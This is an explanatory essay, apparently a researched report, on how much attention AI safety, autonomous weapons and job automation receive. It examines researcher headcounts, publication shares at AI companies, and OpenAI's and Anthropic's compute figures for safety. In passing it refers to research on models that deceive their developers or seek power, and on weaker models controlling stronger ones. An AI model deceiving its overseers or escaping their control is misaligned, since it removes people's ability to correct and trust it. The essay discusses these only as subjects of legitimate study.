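# Is AI safety neglected? How much attention AI researchers give to long-run risks, autonomous weapons and job automation

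## What it means for a research field to be neglected

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) aims to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Much of it is capability research, which tries to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Other researchers study what harm these systems could do and how to prevent it. People who worry about the harm often say that hardly anyone works on preventing it, and that even fewer researchers treat autonomous weapons or the automation of jobs as central problems. Counts of people, money and papers can test those claims, but only once "AI safety" and "neglected" are defined, because both terms can be read narrowly or broadly.

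### The terms

AI safety in the narrow sense is research on keeping highly capable AI systems from acting against human intentions, escaping control or enabling catastrophic misuse, such as making a biological weapon. Much of this research is motivated by existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. The broad sense also includes robustness (whether a system still works when conditions change), reliability, explainability (whether people can find out why a system gave the answer it gave), fairness and related work. An engineer who keeps an X-ray reading program from failing when the hospital buys a new scanner is doing safety work only in the broad sense.

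AI ethics is research on harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. It overlaps with broad AI safety, most clearly on fairness, and the boundary between them shifts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept reliability and effects on the labour market alongside loss of control. Research on bias in language models was therefore within the scope of the leading international report on AI safety in 2025 but not in 2026. Any count of safety researchers depends on a similar choice about which topics to include.

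An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. United Nations guidance similarly describes such systems as identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments argued over the details for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that do excessive or indiscriminate harm. Their expert group adopted a report with a common characterization by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In a United Nations transcript of the negotiations, the chair explains that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. A system still counts if soldiers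 give it a class of targets and leave it to determine which objects to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the draft definition "workable and principled", though the committee also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. None of this is binding law yet. In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding, Jurist reported.

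Job automation means AI doing work that people used to do for pay, which affects employment, wages and bargaining power. Research on these effects is easy to confuse with the research that causes them. Studying what happens to programmers when AI can write software counts as research on job automation, while building that AI is capability research. Similarly, treating autonomous weapons as a problem means studying how to limit, control or ban them.

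### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

The technical use of "neglected" comes from philanthropy. In *Strategic cause selection* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that foundations choose their causes "almost entirely 'from the heart'" and save their critical questions for later. He proposed looking for causes with certain features, including a shortage of other strong philanthropists. A year later, GiveWell (2013) was seeking causes where charitable money and presence were unusually low relative to the importance of the problem, its tractability and the opportunities around it. Karnofsky's later post on policy, *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, listed the criteria in roughly their present form: importance (how much good a victory would do), tractability (how likely a victory is) and crowdedness (the opposite of neglectedness).

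The claim that AI safety is neglected took hold in the mid-2010s among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and among people around the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, lists risks from AI alongside pandemic prevention and global health among the areas that readers might compare in this way.

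The organisation also put the three criteria into a formula, which the EA Forum Wiki's *Problem framework* traces to an article by Robert Wiblin in April 2016. In its current version, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that one extra person does is a product of three fractions:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

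The fractions stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. One new recruit enlarges a field of 100 people by 1 percent and a field of 1,000 by 0.1 percent. Neglectedness affects the product only through this difference.

### Neglected compared with what?

People use the word for at least three different comparisons, and a field can pass one and fail another.

A field may have few resources in absolute terms. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that grew out of GiveWell's project, sets out its current version of the framework in *Strategic Cause Selection*. It estimates, for example, that lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year and that philanthropists spent about $10–15 million a year on the problem before 2024.

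A field may also be neglected in the sense that it has few resources relative to capability research. This ratio can get worse even while the field grows. Suppose safety research grew from 100 people to 200 while capability research grew from 10,000 to 40,000. Safety research would have doubled its staff but gone from one researcher per hundred capability researchers to one per two hundred. The ratio matters because safety researchers must deal with whatever systems capability researchers build. But nobody has a good argument that the right ratio is one to one, just as a country doesn't need as many bridge inspectors as bridge builders, so the ratio alone cannot show that anything is wrong.

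What most people care about, I suspect, is whether a field has less than its problem warrants.

Tuberculosis research is neglected only relative to the burden of the disease. It gets about $800 million a year, which is a large sum, but cancer research gets over $80 billion. By Coefficient Giving's figures, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people and receives roughly a hundred times the money, or about twelve times as much per death.

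This last comparison is also the hardest to make for AI safety. Epidemiologists can count deaths from tuberculosis, but narrow AI safety deals mostly with catastrophes that have not happened. Two people can agree on how many researchers work in the field and still disagree about whether it is neglected, if one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and the other at one in a million.

Karnofsky pointed out that a field can be crowded in some ways and not in others. For example, a policy area may have a great deal of academic research and hardly any think-tank work. Similarly, job automation could be studied by many economists but few AI researchers. 80,000 Hours also warns that the size of a problem and the effort going into it must refer to the same problem. It would be misleading to count only the people working on narrow AI safety while including all the harms covered by the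 broad definition.

### A worked example

Neglect should matter to anyone choosing what to work on, because one more person can add more to a small field than to a large one. Take an invented example in which two research fields have equally important and equally hard problems, but one has 100 people and the other has 1,000. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that a field with R people makes 100 × ln R units of progress. The next person to join the small field then adds 100 × (ln 101 − ln 100), or about 1 unit, while the next person to join the large field adds 100 × (ln 1,001 − ln 1,000), or about 0.1. A newcomer does about ten times as much good in the small field because every doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress, and doubling takes 100 recruits there but 1,000 in the large field.

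The curve can also be used to define how many people a problem warrants. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, describes a funder who compares incremental opportunities until the marginal ones promise similar benefits in every area. With logarithmic returns, this happens when each field's staff is proportional to the importance of its problem. If the small field's problem were three times as important as the other, the best split of the 1,100 people would put 825 in the small field and 275 in the large one. The small field's 100 people would then be about an eighth of the number its problem warranted.

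Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that progress in a research field grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it, because a field usually contains many separate problems of very different difficulty and people tend to take the easy ones first. Some evidence from drug research fits this rule. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research grew exponentially. But Cotton-Barratt offers the rule only as a first approximation, good over a reasonable range, and says that the theory behind it breaks down at the very start and the very end of a field.

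### When a small field is no bargain

This exception matters because many people would say that AI safety is a new field, or was one until recently. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors follows the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and its square root in new ones. If both fields in the example followed the square-root pattern, the newcomer's advantage in the smaller one would be about three times instead of ten.

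In a very small field, each new researcher might even add more than the last. The first few people may have no shared methods, no agreed test problems and nobody to train them, and the twentieth recruit may get more done than the fifth because earlier researchers have provided these things. The essay *Against neglectedness* raises this possibility. 80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales but doubts that they do, because early work also teaches people which problems deserve more effort.

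*Against neglectedness* also raises a more radical objection. Some problems yield almost no benefit until they are completely solved, and the essay gives making advanced AI safe as a possible example, because a nearly correct solution might still end in disaster. Every hour of work on such a problem is equally necessary, whether it goes to the easy early part or the hard late part, so the argument from diminishing returns doesn't apply. This objection seems too strong for AI safety as a whole, since a better way to monitor AI systems can prevent some accidents even if nobody ever finds a complete solution, but it may well be right about parts of the field.

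A field can also seem more neglected than it is because relevant work goes on under other names. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing itself, as 80,000 Hours observes, yet most progress against ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. Similarly, a company may train its chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully in order to please customers, and the people who do this work may never describe themselves as safety researchers. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort towards neglectedness and accounts for indirect work under tractability, since doubling the official field will achieve less if others have already tried the promising ideas for their own reasons. This method is consistent, but anyone who quotes a small official headcount alone will overstate how much remains undone.

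Ageing illustrates another exception. It is in some way responsible for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet few people work on it directly, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. Neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people who would benefit. If they stay away because nothing can be done, a newcomer may be wasting a career.

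The three fractions in the formula cancel, so anyone able to fill them all in would already know how much good an extra person does, and *Against neglectedness* concludes that the middle terms are unnecessary. The terms can still serve as rough clues when a direct estimate isn't possible, but they overlap. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability*, Wiblin has warned that the boundaries between the three questions are blurred. If nobody works on a problem, it stays serious and its easiest solutions remain untried, so a careless scorer can count the same neglect under all three questions. Coefficient Giving now gives considerably more weight to importance than it did a decade ago, and it funds work in crowded fields when the problem is big enough. More people might therefore have good reason to join AI safety even if it turned out not to be neglected.

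### Saying, naming and working

So far "attention" has meant resources, but surveys measure other forms of attention. A researcher can say that a problem matters, name it as a main worry, or work on it. A core problem is one that researchers name first or work on as a main subject, not one they merely agree is important.

Whether a research field looks neglected depends on how attention is measured. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI researchers, 70 might tick a box to say that a risk is important, ten might write it down when asked what worries them most, and three might work on it. A journalist could accurately report either that most of these researchers take the risk seriously or that 97 percent of them do not work on it.

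Calling a problem important, naming it as a main worry and working on it are different measures of attention, and they give different results because they require different levels of commitment. A survey respondent can call ten problems important in a minute. Naming a main worry means choosing one of the ten, and the choice depends heavily on whether the survey offers a list or a blank space. Working on a problem takes years and requires a salary, a project that looks feasible and reviewers who will accept the results. Researchers who measure this work usually count either staff or papers. They usually count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time or the same amount of time split among part-timers. They usually look for papers at the main peer-reviewed AI conferences, where most leading AI research appears. These are chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and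 ICLR, with ACL and EMNLP for research on language.

People can also work on a problem without being concerned about it, as an engineer assigned to filter a chatbot's harmful answers perhaps does. And a researcher may think autonomous weapons are the gravest danger in the field but write no papers about them, believing that a treaty would help and another paper would not. A count of papers would not distinguish this researcher from one who doesn't care about the problem.

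## How many people work on AI safety

The usual estimate is about 1,100. It comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI. In 2022, McAleese counted about 400 full-time equivalents, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy research. The 2025 count was about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. If both counts are right, the technical workforce doubled in three years and the non-technical workforce grew fivefold.

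Both counts are meant to cover AI safety, narrowly defined. In 2022 McAleese defined the field as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded research on biased algorithms and self-driving car safety. For the 2025 count, McAleese looked for organisations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute substantially to it.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese found organisations through ordinary web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool in which an AI model searches the web and compiles a report. McAleese then manually visited each organisation's website, looked at the team page, LinkedIn and who had published what, and settled on a number that was ultimately "an intuitive guess".

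The spreadsheet gives each group's founding year but not its past staff numbers, so McAleese assumed that every group had always been the size it was in 2025. Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2025, so McAleese therefore counted 30 in 2010, the year the company started. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals of technical FTEs from 2010 on grows by 21 percent a year, doubling in a little under four years.

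One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, while the model's estimate was about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look too slow, so on this account the field grew faster than 21 percent. But a search for organisations in 2025 mostly finds those that still exist, and the technical list has only three closed groups, all of which shut in 2024. Groups that closed earlier are probably missing, which would make growth look too fast. Nobody has worked out which error is larger.

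### What is in the table

The first version of the technical table listed Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other. After a reader noticed, McAleese called it a mistake, and the corrected table lists Apart once, with 30. The technical total fell from 645 to 629, or 604 without the three closed groups. This hardly changes the result, but the drop from 50 to 30 for one group suggests that the entries are imprecise.

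More than half of the technical groups have five people or fewer, so the total depends heavily on a few large ones. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with 50 people. Among the companies, Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Several readers found these numbers surprisingly low, and one thought DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. McAleese had looked at the companies' research agendas and papers and counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, but conceded that this could miss many staff who spend some of their time on safety.

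A looser definition of safety work gives very different numbers for the same companies. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people who focus on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Olson counted 373 people, or 3.4 percent of the companies' staff, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at Elon Musk's xAI. The tally has no clear rule for what counts as a safety job, and policing abusive users is very different work from studying whether models deceive their developers. If McAleese had used 200 for OpenAI instead of 15, the technical total would have been 789.

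Counting university researchers raises a similar problem. McAleese lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley at 10, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. The researcher also objected that McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and that many academics do safety research full-time without calling it that or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy. It leaves out, for example, someone who spends half her week on alignment methods but thinks of herself as a language-model researcher. The researcher added that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical list has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese invited readers to send in others.

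The policy count, by contrast, is probably too high. It lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that also studies the ethics and history of AI. One of the centre's researchers guessed that about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI, and suspected the same was true of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, listed at 15. McAleese had tried to count only the relevant fraction of each institute and offered to lower the Leverhulme figure. The largest non-technical entry, at 50, is the European AI Office, a regulator.

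The critic from Berkeley expects the missing people to outnumber the wrongly included ones. That seems right for technical research, where universities and companies employ many people the list misses, but it is much less clear for policy work.

### Did the field double?

The increase from 300 to 600 technical researchers partly reflects differences in how McAleese built the two datasets. The 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations, plus a catch-all entry of about 80 people for independent researchers, other academics and trainees. The 2025 list has no catch-all, but it includes 39 technical groups that already existed in 2022. Many of the people who appear to be new were therefore already working when McAleese made the first count.

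We can also use the 2025 list to estimate the size of the field in 2022. If we assume, as McAleese does, that groups never change size, the estimate is the total 2025 staff of every listed group that existed by 2022.

| | 2022, as counted that year | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 386 | 604 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 294 | 489 |
| Total | 400 | 680 | 1,093 |
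| Yearly growth of the total up to 2025 | 40% | 17% | |

The estimates of 40 percent and 17 percent annual growth differ only in their starting point. The 17 percent figure is probably too low, because some of the older groups must have hired since 2022. But the 40 percent figure compares a short list of groups with a longer one, which probably inflates the growth rate.

The 2022 baseline for non-technical researchers is especially weak. McAleese's first version of the count had 93, but a reader who checked it organisation by organisation counted about 55. The category has also widened. In 2022 McAleese counted researchers, while the 2025 list includes 79 FTEs at groups McAleese labels as advocacy, such as the protest movement Pause AI. Campaigners may do as much for safety as researchers, but adding them to the list does not mean that research grew.

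Another reader noticed a pattern in McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but by 2025 the 2016 estimate was above 100. McAleese explained that the new list was longer and that the old model had each organisation starting small and growing steadily. The reader suspected, more simply, that people tend to get noticed only years after they start. If so, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 would be 50 to 100 percent higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200.

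Some of the growth is real. Groups founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the technical FTEs. They include METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The number of people who list "AI governance" as a research interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. That count doesn't depend on McAleese's list, but it may overstate the growth because researchers choose their own labels and this one has become fashionable.

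### Other headcounts

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,500. The estimate drew on a public database that was missing some organisations entirely at the time. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Benjamin Hilton (2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate to 400 full-time equivalents.

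The current figure is much higher. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites the total of 1,100, calls it a possible undercount for the same reason as the Berkeley critic, and estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. But these risks include small groups seizing power, easier access to biological weapons, and the treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* says that not all of the few thousand work on AI systems that might seek power for themselves, which is the problem most people have in mind when they call AI safety neglected. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number working on misaligned AI alone is "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He says the organisation has commissioned newer estimates but not published them. Nobody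 else seems to have published a full count for 2026.

80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people working on AI safety with the 3,000 to 4,000 employed by the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 employed by the World Health Organization. However, those figures count all staff, including wardens, accountants and fundraisers. One of McAleese's readers cited an even larger figure, the 690,900 "green jobs" in the UK in 2023, and another replied that those are not research jobs.

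McAleese preferred to compare AI safety with focused technical projects. About 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project, which McAleese took as evidence that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. That number came from ChatGPT and may be wrong. The comparison also makes AI safety look easier than it is, because genome researchers knew what a finished genome would look like, while safety researchers still disagree about what would count as a solution. A reader answered that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

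### The training pipeline

Most newcomers enter technical AI safety through a fellowship, where they spend weeks or months on a research project under a mentor. According to an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships that year, and some hundreds more would finish policy programmes. These numbers are hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of 604 people in the technical field. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80 percent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If every programme did as well, the technical field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, about three times McAleese's count.

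Most programmes surely do worse than MATS, which is prestigious and highly selective. Short or remote programmes probably lose more of their fellows to other careers. Some people also complete several fellowships and may be counted more than once in the total. Jobs are also limited, because new researchers need supervision and the field has few senior people to provide it. Employers therefore look for juniors who can already work on their own. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Pranjal Garg collected the projects on offer at MATS and three other programmes after months of applying for short research jobs in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the field training more people than it hires.

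Fellows also make it harder to say how large the field is at any moment. If 2,000 of them each worked full-time for three months, they would supply 500 FTEs over the year, nearly as many as all the technical groups on McAleese's list combined. MATS itself is listed there at 20 FTEs.

### Safety researchers and capability researchers

One of McAleese's readers believed that capability research was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, faster than safety research. The reader said that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years.

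The range presumably comes from tripling in four years, which is 32 percent a year, and doubling every two years, which is 41 percent. OpenAI grew by 78 percent a year. But none of these figures is a count of capability researchers. A company's employees include sales staff, lawyers and its safety team, and the number of papers can rise because each author writes more. The companies in the example are also among the most successful in the industry, and university departments have not grown tenfold.

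If capability research did grow by 35 percent a year and technical safety by 21 percent, the number of capability researchers per technical safety researcher would rise by about 70 percent in five years. The two starting points for 2022 give technical safety growth of 16 or 26 percent, so on this reader's figures it grew more slowly than capability research in either case. With non-technical staff included, the higher estimate of safety growth is 40 percent, which would mean that safety had kept up. The evidence isn't good enough to show whether safety is falling behind, though a widening gap on the technical side seems more likely.

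The ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers depends even more on definitions. In 2022 Benjamin Todd estimated that more than 100,000 people worked on AI capabilities. Using McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs in safety, that is one safety researcher for every 166 capability researchers. If safety has 3,000 people, as 80,000 Hours' "few thousand" might mean, there is one for every 33. The 100,000 figure is also out of date. With growth of 35 percent a year, it would have reached about 250,000 by 2025, and the first ratio would be roughly one to 400.

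McAleese thought Todd's number was far too high, and would count people as capability researchers only if they push the state of the art forward. That would exclude many academics who apply existing methods to crop yields or X-rays. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people remain. There would then be one technical safety researcher for every 17 of them, or one person in safety for every three if safety has 3,000 people. The second comparison is hardly fair, because it uses a generous count for safety and a strict one for capabilities, but people can easily make it without noticing. The highest and lowest estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

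Capability researchers outnumber safety researchers under all of these definitions, but some people could be counted on either side, such as the engineers who train chatbots to follow instructions. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the better ones. 80,000 Hours lists this method as a technical approach to safety. If the strict count reclassified 1,000 of these engineers from capability to safety, the ratio would go from one in 17 to about one in six.

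## Money, computing power and published research at AI companies

Headcounts are an incomplete measure of how much effort the leading AI companies put into safety, because a researcher with thousands of chips can run experiments that are impossible with ten. We would also need to know how they divide their money and computing power (called "compute" in the field). The companies disclose little about either, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on published research, former employees and, since September 2026, Anthropic's own estimate for a single week.

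### Counting publications

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) used a program to collect the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke then used a Google language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The probability of safety was rounded to yes or no, so a title rated 45 percent likely to be about safety counted as a no. For each company, Finke fitted a curve made of joined segments to estimate how likely an item published at any given time was to be about safety.

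The safety share rose at OpenAI, which in Finke's view does better than its reputation. It also rose slightly at DeepMind, where much of the published work is about applications and experimental capabilities. At Anthropic, which people in the field usually rank first for safety, Finke found a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation mostly dates from around 2023. People who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output, in Finke's view, might rank them equally.

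"Robust" seems too strong. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year, so a few posts can change its trend. Finke added in a cross-post on the forum LessWrong that even the 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. A reader there noticed that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the program had not searched. If Anthropic gradually moved its safety writing to that blog, some of the apparent decline would come from leaving it out. Finke agreed to include the blog in a second version.

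The items are also hard to compare. A short blog post counts as much as a paper that took a year, and companies are more selective about what they put on their blogs than about what they list in an index of papers. Finke thinks that, of the three shares, DeepMind's most closely reflects how the company's researchers divide their time.

### What the companies don't publish

Another reader of the cross-post raised the most serious objection, arguing that public data cannot answer Finke's question at all. The companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better language model, but many of them willingly publish safety work, especially if it is commercially useful. Safety's share of their published research would then overstate its share of all their research. If a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects and publishes eight of each, safety makes up half of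 its published projects but only a tenth of the total.

Finke assumed that successful capability results would be published after a delay of about six months. The reader replied that they mostly aren't.

DeepMind is hard to compare with OpenAI because it also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models. It can publish this research without helping its competitors, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its output than of OpenAI's. The reader thought the important number was the share of work on the most advanced language models that goes to safety, and the companies don't publish most of that work.

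If a company publishes less of its capability research each year, the safety share of its published work will rise even if its researchers keep working on the same things. This might explain some of OpenAI's apparent improvement. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found signs of a general decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at DeepMind. They also cited reporting that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

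The bias may not be the same everywhere, since safety researchers at DeepMind also tell Finke that they have trouble getting resources or permission to publish. But for language models the objection is probably right, and published shares are better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

### A larger sample, and the 4 percent

Strauss and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, a broad category that included bias as well as alignment.

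Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got half a paper. By this count, 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities' were about safety or reliability.

Their best-known finding is a different, much lower figure. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers (67 out of 1,527) dealt with what the researchers call high-stakes areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. For the universities, the share was 6 percent (217 out of 3,578). The universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had eight. Neither group had any papers on the risk that people will become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them.

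This figure doesn't measure the share of company research that is about safety, because Strauss and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. Their search for finance papers picked up anything containing "finance" or "financial", and they classed only 18 percent of those papers as safety research. The 4 percent can therefore include a paper on making a model more useful to bankers, and it can leave out a paper on chatbots that mislead patients if that paper doesn't use the keywords.

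The averages also reflect DeepMind more than its competitors, because it accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic.

Strauss and colleagues argue that company safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while problems that appear once people use the products get little attention. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises existential risk. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI might welcome this finding, because they want companies to study alignment, even if some of that research also helps companies sell chatbots.

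### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would put 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" into the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. It announced a new team to solve the problem within four years, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

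OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which could be a much smaller share of what it used over the next four years. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then, and went on to use 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. It would use 1,500 units in total and could keep its promise with 20 of them, or 1.3 percent.

It was also unclear when the team would get the compute. One person familiar with the team's work said that nobody had told the team how to calculate its share (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The share might have been 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

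About half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received much less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and they routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between reviews. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

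The New Yorker later reported that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team's work into broader research. In written testimony to the US Senate that September, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, said that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

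Senators had already asked about the pledge that summer. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its compute to safety research or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman said that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

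OpenAI has a point, because it said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, which is only part of narrow AI safety, and described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models as additional to the new team's. By 2024 OpenAI was counting broad AI safety towards the total, which made the promise much easier to keep.

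The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded by using most of the compute at the end. To check, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 and which projects it counts toward the promise.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI itself took about 12 percent. These categories may overlap, since an AI agent can also run safety experiments.

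According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautioned that the share of compute does not directly measure the effort going into safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. The caveat is reasonable because a team could spend months reading a model's answers or designing a test while using hardly any chips. Figures from a single week can also be misleading, since a large training run would lower the safety share even if every safety project kept all its chips.

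Anthropic's 6 percent also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 percent. Anthropic estimated the share of one week's research compute that it used for safety in 2026, while OpenAI promised a share of its 2023 stock of compute for use over four years. The 1 to 2 percent reported for OpenAI's team is, if anything, a closer comparison, but it covers one team, while Anthropic's figure covers all its safety work.

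Outsiders currently have to trust Anthropic's classification. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal data so they can monitor figures like these.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more demanding system. Each company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every job it runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen designed this to check whether companies had slowed capability research, and they admit that the basic version would not reliably catch a company determined to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points, the error would be as large as the whole safety share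 that Anthropic reported.

### Comparing the money

Spending on capabilities is easier to find, though most published figures also include other things. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, more than several of the largest drug companies. That figure includes its safety research. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found that Anthropic's stock-market filing lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which presumably includes contracts that are not leases. Neither figure is a research budget, because Anthropic will also use the compute to serve its customers.

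The four biggest cloud computing companies are on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This figure is a poor measure of capability research to set against safety budgets, because much of the infrastructure will run existing models for paying customers, and safety researchers use some of it too.

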